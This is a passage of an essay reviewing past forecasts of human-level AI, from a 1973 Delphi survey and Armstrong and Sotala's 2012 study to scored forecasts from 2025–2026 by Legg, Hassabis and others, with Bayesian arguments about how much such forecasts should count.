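The survey credited to Firschein and Coles in Wang and Potter's list of predictions is an accidental duplicate of the 1972 poll, which AI Impacts found mentioned in their paper. That paper, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), reports a different survey. It considered human-level thought still remote, and asked experts when prototypes and commercial versions of less ambitious machines would appear.

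The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and may then change their own. According to IEEE Spectrum (1974), 41 experts took part. The researchers also presented 21 imaginary products to a workshop in San Francisco, where participants played consultants to an invented company, International Artificial Intelligence Products. The workshop participants thought most of the products were likely to be available within 15 years.

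The table gives the dates when the article expected prototypes of seven of these products, with a rough judgement of what happened.

| Product | Prototype expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people by voice, fingerprints or face | late 1970s | police computers matched fingerprints by about 1980 |
| Factory robot with sight and manual skill | about 1980 | camera-guided robots did a few simple jobs by the early 1980s |
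| Automatic medical diagnosis | about 1980 | research programs did this in narrow areas, using findings that people typed in |
| Game player that learns a new game as a person would | by 1980 | 2017 at the earliest |
| General system that monitors information and draws conclusions | early 1980s | 2020s |
| Tutor near the level of a human teacher | early 1980s | 2020s at the earliest |
| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | mid-1980s | about 2016 |

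The first three forecasts came roughly true, at least for prototypes that did part of the job. The other four were about 30 to 40 years too early. The 2017 date for games refers to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. Programmers still had to write the rules into the system, whereas a person can learn a game from a spoken explanation. The date for dictation is when a system built by Microsoft's researchers first matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations. The 1997 dictation program made far more mistakes.

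The products that came late needed broad knowledge or had to cope with whatever people said to them. The article explained that a computer needs an enormous store of knowledge to work out what "it" refers to in an ordinary sentence, and that programs that deduce facts get slower the more facts they have. It also recognized that people tend to overestimate what is possible in the near future. Even so, it predicted that machines that would have to solve these problems were about ten years away.

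The product dates are hard to reconcile with the 1972 survey. A tutor near the level of a human teacher needs much of what an intelligent adult has, including fluent conversation and a sense of what the pupil has misunderstood. The article predicted a prototype tutor by the early 1980s, while the typical survey respondent expected machines with adult intelligence in 2022. The two groups may have differed, and a prototype can be very limited. The experts may also have expected a concrete product sooner because it was easier to imagine.

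The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in their method. The three rounds took each expert about five hours in total, and some who disliked the questions answered half-heartedly. The researchers also asked the experts to rate their own expertise so they could give more weight to the best-informed. Most rated themselves moderately expert. The researchers thought this was because experts underrated themselves and novices overrated themselves, which gave the novices' answers too much weight.

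### The claim that AI is always twenty years away

In a 2012 study, Armstrong and Sotala looked for such habits in all 95 dated predictions on the original list, including those made after 2000. They expected the predictions to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. People who forecast human-level AI are predicting a single event and may wait a whole career to find out if they were right.

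Armstrong and Sotala also separated "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that can be done with enough money and effort, and managers can often estimate how long it will take. Insight depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for so long that they thought a proof was probably not close. A proof made with AI came 14 years later, in November 2026. They thought that forecasts based on computer speed treated AI as pure grind, often without arguing that no new insights were needed.

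Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36%, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. A common explanation is that forecasters favor a date about twenty years away because it is soon enough to make their work seem important and late enough that nobody will check in time to embarrass them. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering weak evidence of such a preference. It may be even weaker than that, since some ten-year span has to be the most popular, and a person can honestly believe that something is twenty years off.

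They then looked at the 15 predictions that had failed by 2012. The spread of horizons among these was much like the spread in the whole list, so they concluded that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts showed that this argument does not work.

Short forecasts fail first, so the failed forecasts can look different from the whole list even if forecasters' habits haven't changed. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict human-level AI, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010, all three 10-year forecasts have failed, along with two of the 20-year forecasts and one of the 30-year forecasts. The 10-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of all forecasts.

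If the failures resemble the whole list, recent forecasters must have used shorter horizons than earlier ones. AI Impacts therefore concluded that the resemblance is a reason to think old and new predictions differ, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. With only 15 failures, the resemblance could also be due to chance.

### Grace's correction

The 2012 study's most quoted result was that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts", and found that 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. They concluded that working in a relevant field did not make people better at estimating a date.

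The conclusion rests on a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, explains that the published data have no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They do have a column for how each person reached the prediction, with options such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions are labelled "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts. Sotala agreed that this label must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

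"Expert authority" seems to mean that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. An AI researcher who gave reasons would count as a "non-expert", and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions would count as an "expert". Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, was one of the 62 "experts". Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who worked on general AI, were among the 33 "non-experts".

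Good, Moravec, Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Schmidhuber each appear at least once with the label and at least once without it. This overlap helps explain why the two groups gave similar dates, but Grace calculated that the repeats make up only a little over 10% of the data, so they are a small part of the problem.

The finding about experts therefore no longer holds, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted this. Other results still hold because they didn't depend on separating experts from non-experts. About a third of all the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, and the predicted dates differ by decades. Most of those dates were still in the future, so even a correct comparison could have shown only whether experts gave different dates from non-experts, not whether they were more accurate.

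Armstrong then supplied new figures, using AI Impacts' classification of the forecasters. "AGI researchers" are those who work directly toward artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, rather than on a particular skill.

| Group | Predicts AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicts AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
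| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. Half of the people outside AI and futurism expected to wait more than 75 years, compared with about a fifth of the AI researchers. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favoured 10 to 25 years. That preference is clear among AGI researchers and futurists, but only 27% of the other AI researchers fell in that 15-year range, which is a weak cluster. He also warned that the data were very sparse.

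### Tests of bias

AI Impacts used its revised list to test several suspicions about people who publish forecasts, including that they are more excited about AI than their colleagues. The surveys it examined gave dates about a decade later on average than public statements by similar people, but the gap varied a lot. In Kruel's interviews, AI researchers gave a median of 2062, compared with 2051 in statements. The AGI researchers he interviewed gave 2031, two years earlier than in statements.

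The true gap may be wider, because the year AI Impacts records for a public statement is only the latest the speaker could have meant. The 1970s figures also show a gap. All six public predictions from before 1980 allowed less than 30 years, while the median in the 1972 survey was 50 years.

AI Impacts also reports modest evidence that the wording of a question affects the answer. People tend to give later dates when asked how likely an event is by a certain year than when asked for the year it reaches a certain probability. The 1972 respondents answered with a number of years, so a differently worded poll might have made them look even more cautious.

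People who choose to work on general AI may be those who already think it is close. In predictions made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. The groups had only 13 and 16 members, respectively, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions in earlier years. It concluded that experts in general, and AGI researchers in particular, probably expect AI too soon.

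That conclusion now needs revising. Selection explains why AGI researchers differ from their colleagues, but it doesn't show which group is right. Leading researchers in 2026 expect human-level machines within a few years, so 2033 looks like a better guess than 2051. The AGI researchers' enthusiasm for the subject may have made them unrepresentative, but they may also have been more accurate.

A third suspicion is that forecasters always say AI is the same number of years away. AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that the two groups expected AI after similar lengths of time. For any given number of years, the shares of the two groups expecting AI within that time differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The correlation between the year of a prediction and how many years away it placed AI was only 0.13, where 0 means no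 relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so opinions had little time to change.

The six predictions from before 1980 are the exception, since all of them fall below the list's median horizon of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability that all six would is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Early public forecasters were therefore probably more optimistic than later ones. Six is a small sample, though, and the 63 people who answered the main question in the 1972 survey were not optimistic.

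AI Impacts points out that a sensible person could keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away, so a constant horizon doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters ignore what happens around them. Suppose someone has no idea how hard the problem is and gives AI a 2.3% chance of arriving in any year. Their median wait is about 30 years, and if 30 years pass without AI and nothing else changes their mind, it is still about 30 years. Keeping the same estimate is reasonable if the breakthrough could come at any time, but less so if the field makes steady, visible progress.

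The last suspicion is that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. The famous forecasters seem to fit the pattern. Good was 77 for most of 1994, the middle of the range he predicted in 1970. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029, and Moravec will turn 90 in 2038.

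The wider list does not support the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Chance alone would put 22% in that eleven-year window if the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over 50 years. If the law held, older forecasters should also expect AI sooner, but AI Impacts found practically no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the number of years they gave until AI. Some well-known forecasters do not fit the law either. Solomonoff would have been 110 in 2036, and Bostrom will be only 60 in 2033.

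## How much the record should count when judging current forecasts

In 2026, several leaders of AI companies expect human-level machines within a few years, and critics reply that people have said the same since the 1950s. The critics are right about the history, but how much it should lower confidence in current forecasts depends on what a run of failed forecasts can prove.

### What past failures can prove

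Muehlhauser undertook his 2016 study partly because he had met the view that AI is prone to hype, so people should expect today's forecasts to be too optimistic as well. People who argue this way ignore the details of a new forecast and judge it by the outcomes of its reference class, the set of similar past forecasts. Hubert Dreyfus made this kind of argument as early as 1965 in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Armstrong and colleagues summarise the pattern he saw as early success leading to lofty claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Since then, every forecast of human-level machine intelligence whose date has passed has failed. On this view, people should expect something forecast "within three years" to take many years longer.

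Every forecast due before the first success must fail, however near the success is. By the end of 1996, every forecast that a computer would be world chess champion by then had failed, starting with Simon's. Anyone who then expected a long wait was proved wrong within five months. Alchemists also failed every time, and they never made gold. An unbroken run of failures therefore cannot show by itself whether success is near or will never come.

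The long wait for human-level machine intelligence is some evidence that it won't arrive soon. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has not happened in *n* years, the chance that it happens next year is 1 in *n* + 2. Seventy years after the Dartmouth workshop, that is 1 in 72. Applying the rule year by year gives about a 5% chance of human-level machine intelligence by the end of 2030. But the rule treats all years alike, and the forecaster has to choose when to start counting. Starting from 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, gives 14 years without success and a 21% chance by the end of 2030. Both figures use the record correctly, but the record doesn't show which starting point is right.

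Planners may not need to choose between 5% and 21%. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that defence planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are.

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded instead that forecasters should be less certain in both directions. The dates in their collection had a standard deviation of 26 years, even without those beyond 2100. They also found that spelling out a forecast's hidden assumptions usually weakens it, because the forecast no longer applies to any future in which an assumption fails.

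Widening a forecast's range is different from moving it later. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2035 to 2044, which leaves no chance of it by 2030. If they widen the range to 2027–2052, the midpoint stays the same, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 rises to 4 in 26, or 15%, and the chance of arrival after 2044 rises from zero to 31%. A critic who uses the record only to argue against early dates therefore misses that widening a range can also make early dates more likely.

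Muehlhauser thinks the collection is too narrow to support any strong conclusions. He found that the failure of the early hype was well known in the field, which also counts against adding years to current forecasts. Forecasters in 2026 know the record too, and may have allowed for it before naming a date. A reader who then moves the date later could be counting the same failures twice.

He also asked himself whether he would have seen through the optimism of the 1960s. When he read Dreyfus's report for the study, he found it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But he was not sure he would have believed it at the time, or even read a philosopher's criticism of well-known computer scientists. Armstrong and colleagues add that, judging by expertise, people should have trusted the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop over Dreyfus, but Dreyfus turned out to be more accurate. So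 the record is a reason not to trust experts too much, but it gives little help in choosing which outsider to trust instead.

The case for widening the range of dates in a forecast seems the strongest of these. Many confident dates have failed, which is a good reason to be less confident about any date. These failures alone don't show that AI is further away than one thought.

### What one more forecast is worth

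The rule for updating a belief on new evidence is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. When the evidence is a forecast, the likelihood ratio is the chance that the forecaster would make that forecast if the claim were true, divided by the chance that they would make it if the claim were false.

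Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AI is about 20 years away. Then you hear a forecaster say "about 20 years", as roughly a third of those in the 2012 collection did. If a third of forecasters would say this whether or not it were true, you had a one in three chance of hearing it either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and your estimate stays at 30%.

Now suppose forecasters are twice as likely to say "about 20 years" when it is true as when it is false. The ratio of 2 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it. Your odds double to 0.86, so one such forecast raises your belief from 30% to 0.86 / 1.86, or 46%.

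A mixture of habit and judgement gives a result between these. Suppose a third of forecasters say "about 20 years" out of habit, while the rest look at the evidence and say it 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. You would then hear it 73% of the time if it were true and 47% if it were false, a ratio of about 1.6, which raises your belief to 40%.

Agreement between forecasters adds evidence only if they reached their views separately. Three independent forecasts, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by eight and raise a 30% probability to 77%. If the second and third forecasters were repeating the first, the probability would rise only to 46%. Most of the published forecasts in the old collection come from a few connected groups, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

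Distrusting a forecaster is a reason to ignore the forecast, but not by itself a reason to expect AI later. Suppose an executive promises AI within three years to attract investors, and would do so whatever the evidence. The promise has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change your belief. It would justify expecting AI later only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that the executive is more likely to make the promise when AI is far away than when it is near. That is possible, for example if companies make bolder promises when progress stalls and money runs short, but the failed forecasts of 1970 to 2000 do not establish it.

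### How other long-range forecasters did

So few AI forecasts have come due that it helps to look at people who predicted other technology decades ahead. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future when you don't pick only the ones famous for being right. To answer him, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, for which the consultancy Arb Research graded the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb graded only predictions from their nonfiction and interviews, which were not what had made them famous.

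The table gives the share of predictions that came true, leaving out the ambiguous ones. All the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead. Arb counted a prediction as difficult if it went beyond the trends of its time or was unusually detailed.

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 41% | 6% |

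In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did worst, and Karnofsky thought many of Heinlein's correct predictions were obvious, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel.

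Karnofsky concludes that the three writers together were mediocre but far from clueless, and that more careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously. He has a stake in this conclusion because he argues that AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The grading is also generous in not counting ambiguous predictions as wrong. Doing so would lower the overall scores to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein.

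A bigger limitation is that most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb filled in the writer's average. The scores therefore measure whether the writers knew what would become possible, not when. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on old technology forecasts and histories of invention, found that futurists tended to be much better than educated opinion at judging what would be feasible, but often expected it too early. Arb's study provides little evidence about the accuracy of dates, which are what people most want from AI forecasts.

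The best-known professional forecast of the 1960s, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, had a similar hit rate. Karnofsky cites a 2002 paper that judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener as having been 90% to 95% confident, which would give them a Brier score of 0.45 to 0.50. They would have scored about 0.25, which is roughly twice as good, by giving every forecast a 45% or 50% chance. Karnofsky argues that they were overconfident but still had something worth hearing. This fits the case for widening, since a reader could have used the same list with less confidence in each item.

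Luu reaches a harsher verdict from a different sample, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Of those he could score, Patrick Dixon had the highest hit rate, at 10%, and Kurzweil got 7%. Armstrong's volunteers had given Kurzweil 42%, and the gap is so wide that hit rates from separate studies aren't comparable.

A high hit rate can also come from caution. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of the bets Luu counted, mostly by waiting for someone to make an extreme claim and betting against it. Caplan's bets are useful evidence against wild claims, but Luu points out that someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

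Luu found that the better forecasters knew their subject in detail and examined their own mistakes. For example, the engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his 2004 predictions right, thought other people had graded them too kindly. The weaker futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything and cited their past successes to promote their next predictions.

### Recent scoring points both ways

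Two reviews of recent AI forecasts reached opposite conclusions. Jessica Taylor's yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, marks one of twelve predictions about 2025 as correct, one as partly correct and ten as false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, and the tenth, her own from 2023, underestimated it. The sceptic Gary Marcus made the correct prediction, that no system would manage more than four of an agreed list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

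In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The table gives some of the comparisons from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about world politics.

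| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
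| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The reviews mostly differ in whose forecasts they cover. Taylor collected striking public statements and warns that people who make them are more likely to expect impressive things of AI. Many of Todd's figures come from panels and surveys that put the same questions to everyone, including people who would never have announced a date. The older forecasts showed the same gap between public statements and surveys. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also lists public statements, selecting the "loudest" ones. By September, one of its five settled forecasts had proved correct, but five is too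 few to add much.

The two reviews also stop at different times, and some predictions that Taylor lists as failures came true soon afterwards. Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor marks this false, but an OpenAI system solved one in September 2026, about eight months after the deadline. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would do this by the end of 2027. On that question Todd's Brier score is 0.86, while a forecast of 60% or more would score 0.16 or better. A list of hits and misses does not show this difference, because it counts McLau's prediction as a failure and would have left the 2054 median unresolved for decades.

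Something similar happened to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in March 2025 expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor rightly counts this as a miss. Claude had reached that share of Anthropic's own code by September 2026, 18 months after the prediction. Todd suggests that when company leaders expect something in six months, readers should allow six to 18. Amodei's forecast came true at the far end of that range, and only for his own company.

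Todd's review is biased toward what is easy to measure, since most of his questions concern test scores and revenue. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, where his median forecast was $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. He traces his forecasts of overly slow progress to two mistakes. He assumed that the faster progress seen since 2024 might revert to the old trend, and he thought of test scores as rising by equal amounts when they had been rising by equal multiples.

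The superforecasters' results are a reason not to judge people by their general record. In a 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks, with rewards for accuracy and good arguments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Their median date for "advanced AI", a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests, was 2060, while the experts' was 2046. These forecasts are still open, but Hadshar cautioned that there was little evidence that skill at short-range political questions carries over to AI, and Todd's results since then support this.

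The superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on the question. They gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but in a survey after the tournament they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey set a higher bar, defining AGI as cheap systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change, but the answers are still hard to reconcile.

### What earns a forecast more weight

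A forecast deserves more weight if others can check its inputs. Sarma and colleagues name three informative inputs, which are the trend in computing power, company investment, and scaling laws (the regular improvements in models as developers train them with more computation and data). Forecasts of hardware parity did better than the period's other predictions because forecasters started from a measured trend. Published inputs also make mistakes easier to correct. When Cotra's brain-anchored model turned out to assume too little progress in algorithms, others could replace that one number and see how far the forecast date moved.

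Armstrong and colleagues likewise recommend breaking the problem into parts, and having experts design a simple model whose answer replaces their own judgement. They also propose testing a trend by asking whether it would have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, passes fairly well because many competing companies kept it going. A forecast based on the spacing of past revolutions, such as the agricultural and industrial ones, does badly because climate or a shortage of coal could easily have shifted their dates.

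Forecasts that state ranges or probabilities also deserve more weight, because they show what the forecaster is ruling out. On Taylor's list of predictions for 2026, one person saw "zero chance" that AGI, defined as AI capable of doing all jobs, would fail to arrive by the end of the year. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, that forecast will have a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Someone who had given a 20% chance of AGI arriving would score 0.04 and would have given readers a better idea of the uncertainty.

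The best evidence of skill is a set of interim predictions that have already come due. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will anyone be able to score the AGI 2027 prediction?"; Lee, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition graded its last ten predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. A prediction with several conditions counted as a hit only if all of them came true. Readers can use this honest record to judge the next set of predictions.

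The new set ends with "AGI 2027", but the report does not define AGI. Lee contrasts this with a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which wrote down its definition before forecasting. Under that definition, AGI must beat the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical work tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person. In a spring 2026 survey, the panel's median date was 2050. Nobody can tell how much of the 23-year gap is real disagreement until Benaich defines the term, and by then the result may influence the definition.

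Definitions account for large differences even within one survey. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Estimates that move so far in a year cannot have rested on much evidence, although the shift toward earlier dates agrees with other methods.

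A forecaster's fame should count for less than it usually does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, had made the forecast, and checking whether it still sounds convincing.

### Legg, Hassabis and Quiggin

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has one of the best-documented forecasts. In a 2011 interview with Alexander Kruel, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Taylor quotes him in 2025 as saying that this now meant a 50% chance within three years. Digg reported that in November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

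Legg's record deserves weight because he stated a range and gave a low probability to AI arriving by 2018, which it did not. He has also kept the same median date for 15 years, rather than always predicting that AI is 20 years away, so his predicted wait has shrunk from 17 years to about one.

The updating rule shows how strong the evidence must be to justify his latest estimate. If the 40 percentage points between his 2018 and 2028 dates are spread evenly, at four points a year, his 2011 forecast put 42% of the probability before the end of 2026. Of the remaining 58 points, four fall in 2027. If he had learned nothing since 2011 except that AI had not arrived, he should now give it a 7% chance before 2028. To raise that to 65%, he would have to regard the progress since 2011 as about 25 times more likely if AI arrives before 2028 than if it does not.

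Some of the difference may come from the definition, because "Minimal AGI" sounds like an easier target than the one he was asked about in 2011. The rest seems hard to justify. The progress is strong evidence against a wait of a century, but it would look much the same if human-level AI were coming in 2032. Legg's forecast can at least be scored soon, at the end of 2027, when it will get 0.12 if he is right and 0.42 if he is wrong.

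Demis Hassabis attracted attention in October 2026 by shortening his estimate of when AGI will arrive. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) (roughly, "From 'three to five years' to 'two to three years': Hassabis predicts AGI will come sooner"), he thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and in October he said two to three.

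His forecast dates have moved less than the headlines suggest. His June estimate implied mid-2029 to mid-2031, and his October estimate implies late 2028 to late 2029. Taylor quotes him in 2025 as saying "probably like 3-5 years away", which meant 2028 to 2030. The October range falls within that one, so the wait has shortened since 2025 mostly because time has passed. A stable date is a good sign, since someone forecasting out of habit would keep pushing it back.

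Hassabis gives no probability for his range, and he has published few inputs that anyone could check. The article links his confidence partly to Isomorphic Labs, a drug company he also runs, which planned to apply for its first clinical trial by the end of 2026. Readers can check that soon, but a drug trial would be little evidence of when a machine will have every human cognitive ability. Todd's correction for company leaders, if applied to years instead of months, would turn two to three years into two to nine, or late 2028 to late 2035. Nobody has tested it over such a long period. Legg and Hassabis also work at the same company and see much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasters.

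John Quiggin, an Australian economist, takes the opposite view. Quiggin (2026), *The Singularity has been postponed*, is subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", a reference to the old joke that fusion is always 20 years away. Read as a forecast, the subtitle gives no range or probability and doesn't define superhuman AI, and 20 years is the most common figure in the old collection of predictions. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it is barely evidence of when superhuman AI will arrive. It also implies a date of about 2046, only a year later than the 2045 date for the Singularity in Kurzweil's 2005 book.

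Quiggin's argument is better than the subtitle. Most of the post is his 2005 review of that book, and some of the review's claims can now be checked. He doubted that Kurzweil's revolution in nanotechnology was under way, and molecular robots still do not exist. He reported that industry plans allowed for perhaps another hundredfold increase in computing power. That was a little low, since chips have gone from hundreds of millions of transistors to about 92 billion in the largest graphics card of 2025. He also observed that progress in technology outside computing had slowed drastically, and that Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier.

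These are reasons to expect the economy to change slowly, but they are weak evidence of how able the machines will become. Quiggin has been right about the economy so far, since AI has yet to show up clearly in output or employment. The researchers polled in 2023 made the same distinction, forecasting that work would be fully automated 69 years after machines could outperform people at every task. Someone could consistently accept Hassabis's date for the machines and Quiggin's doubts about how fast they will change everything else.
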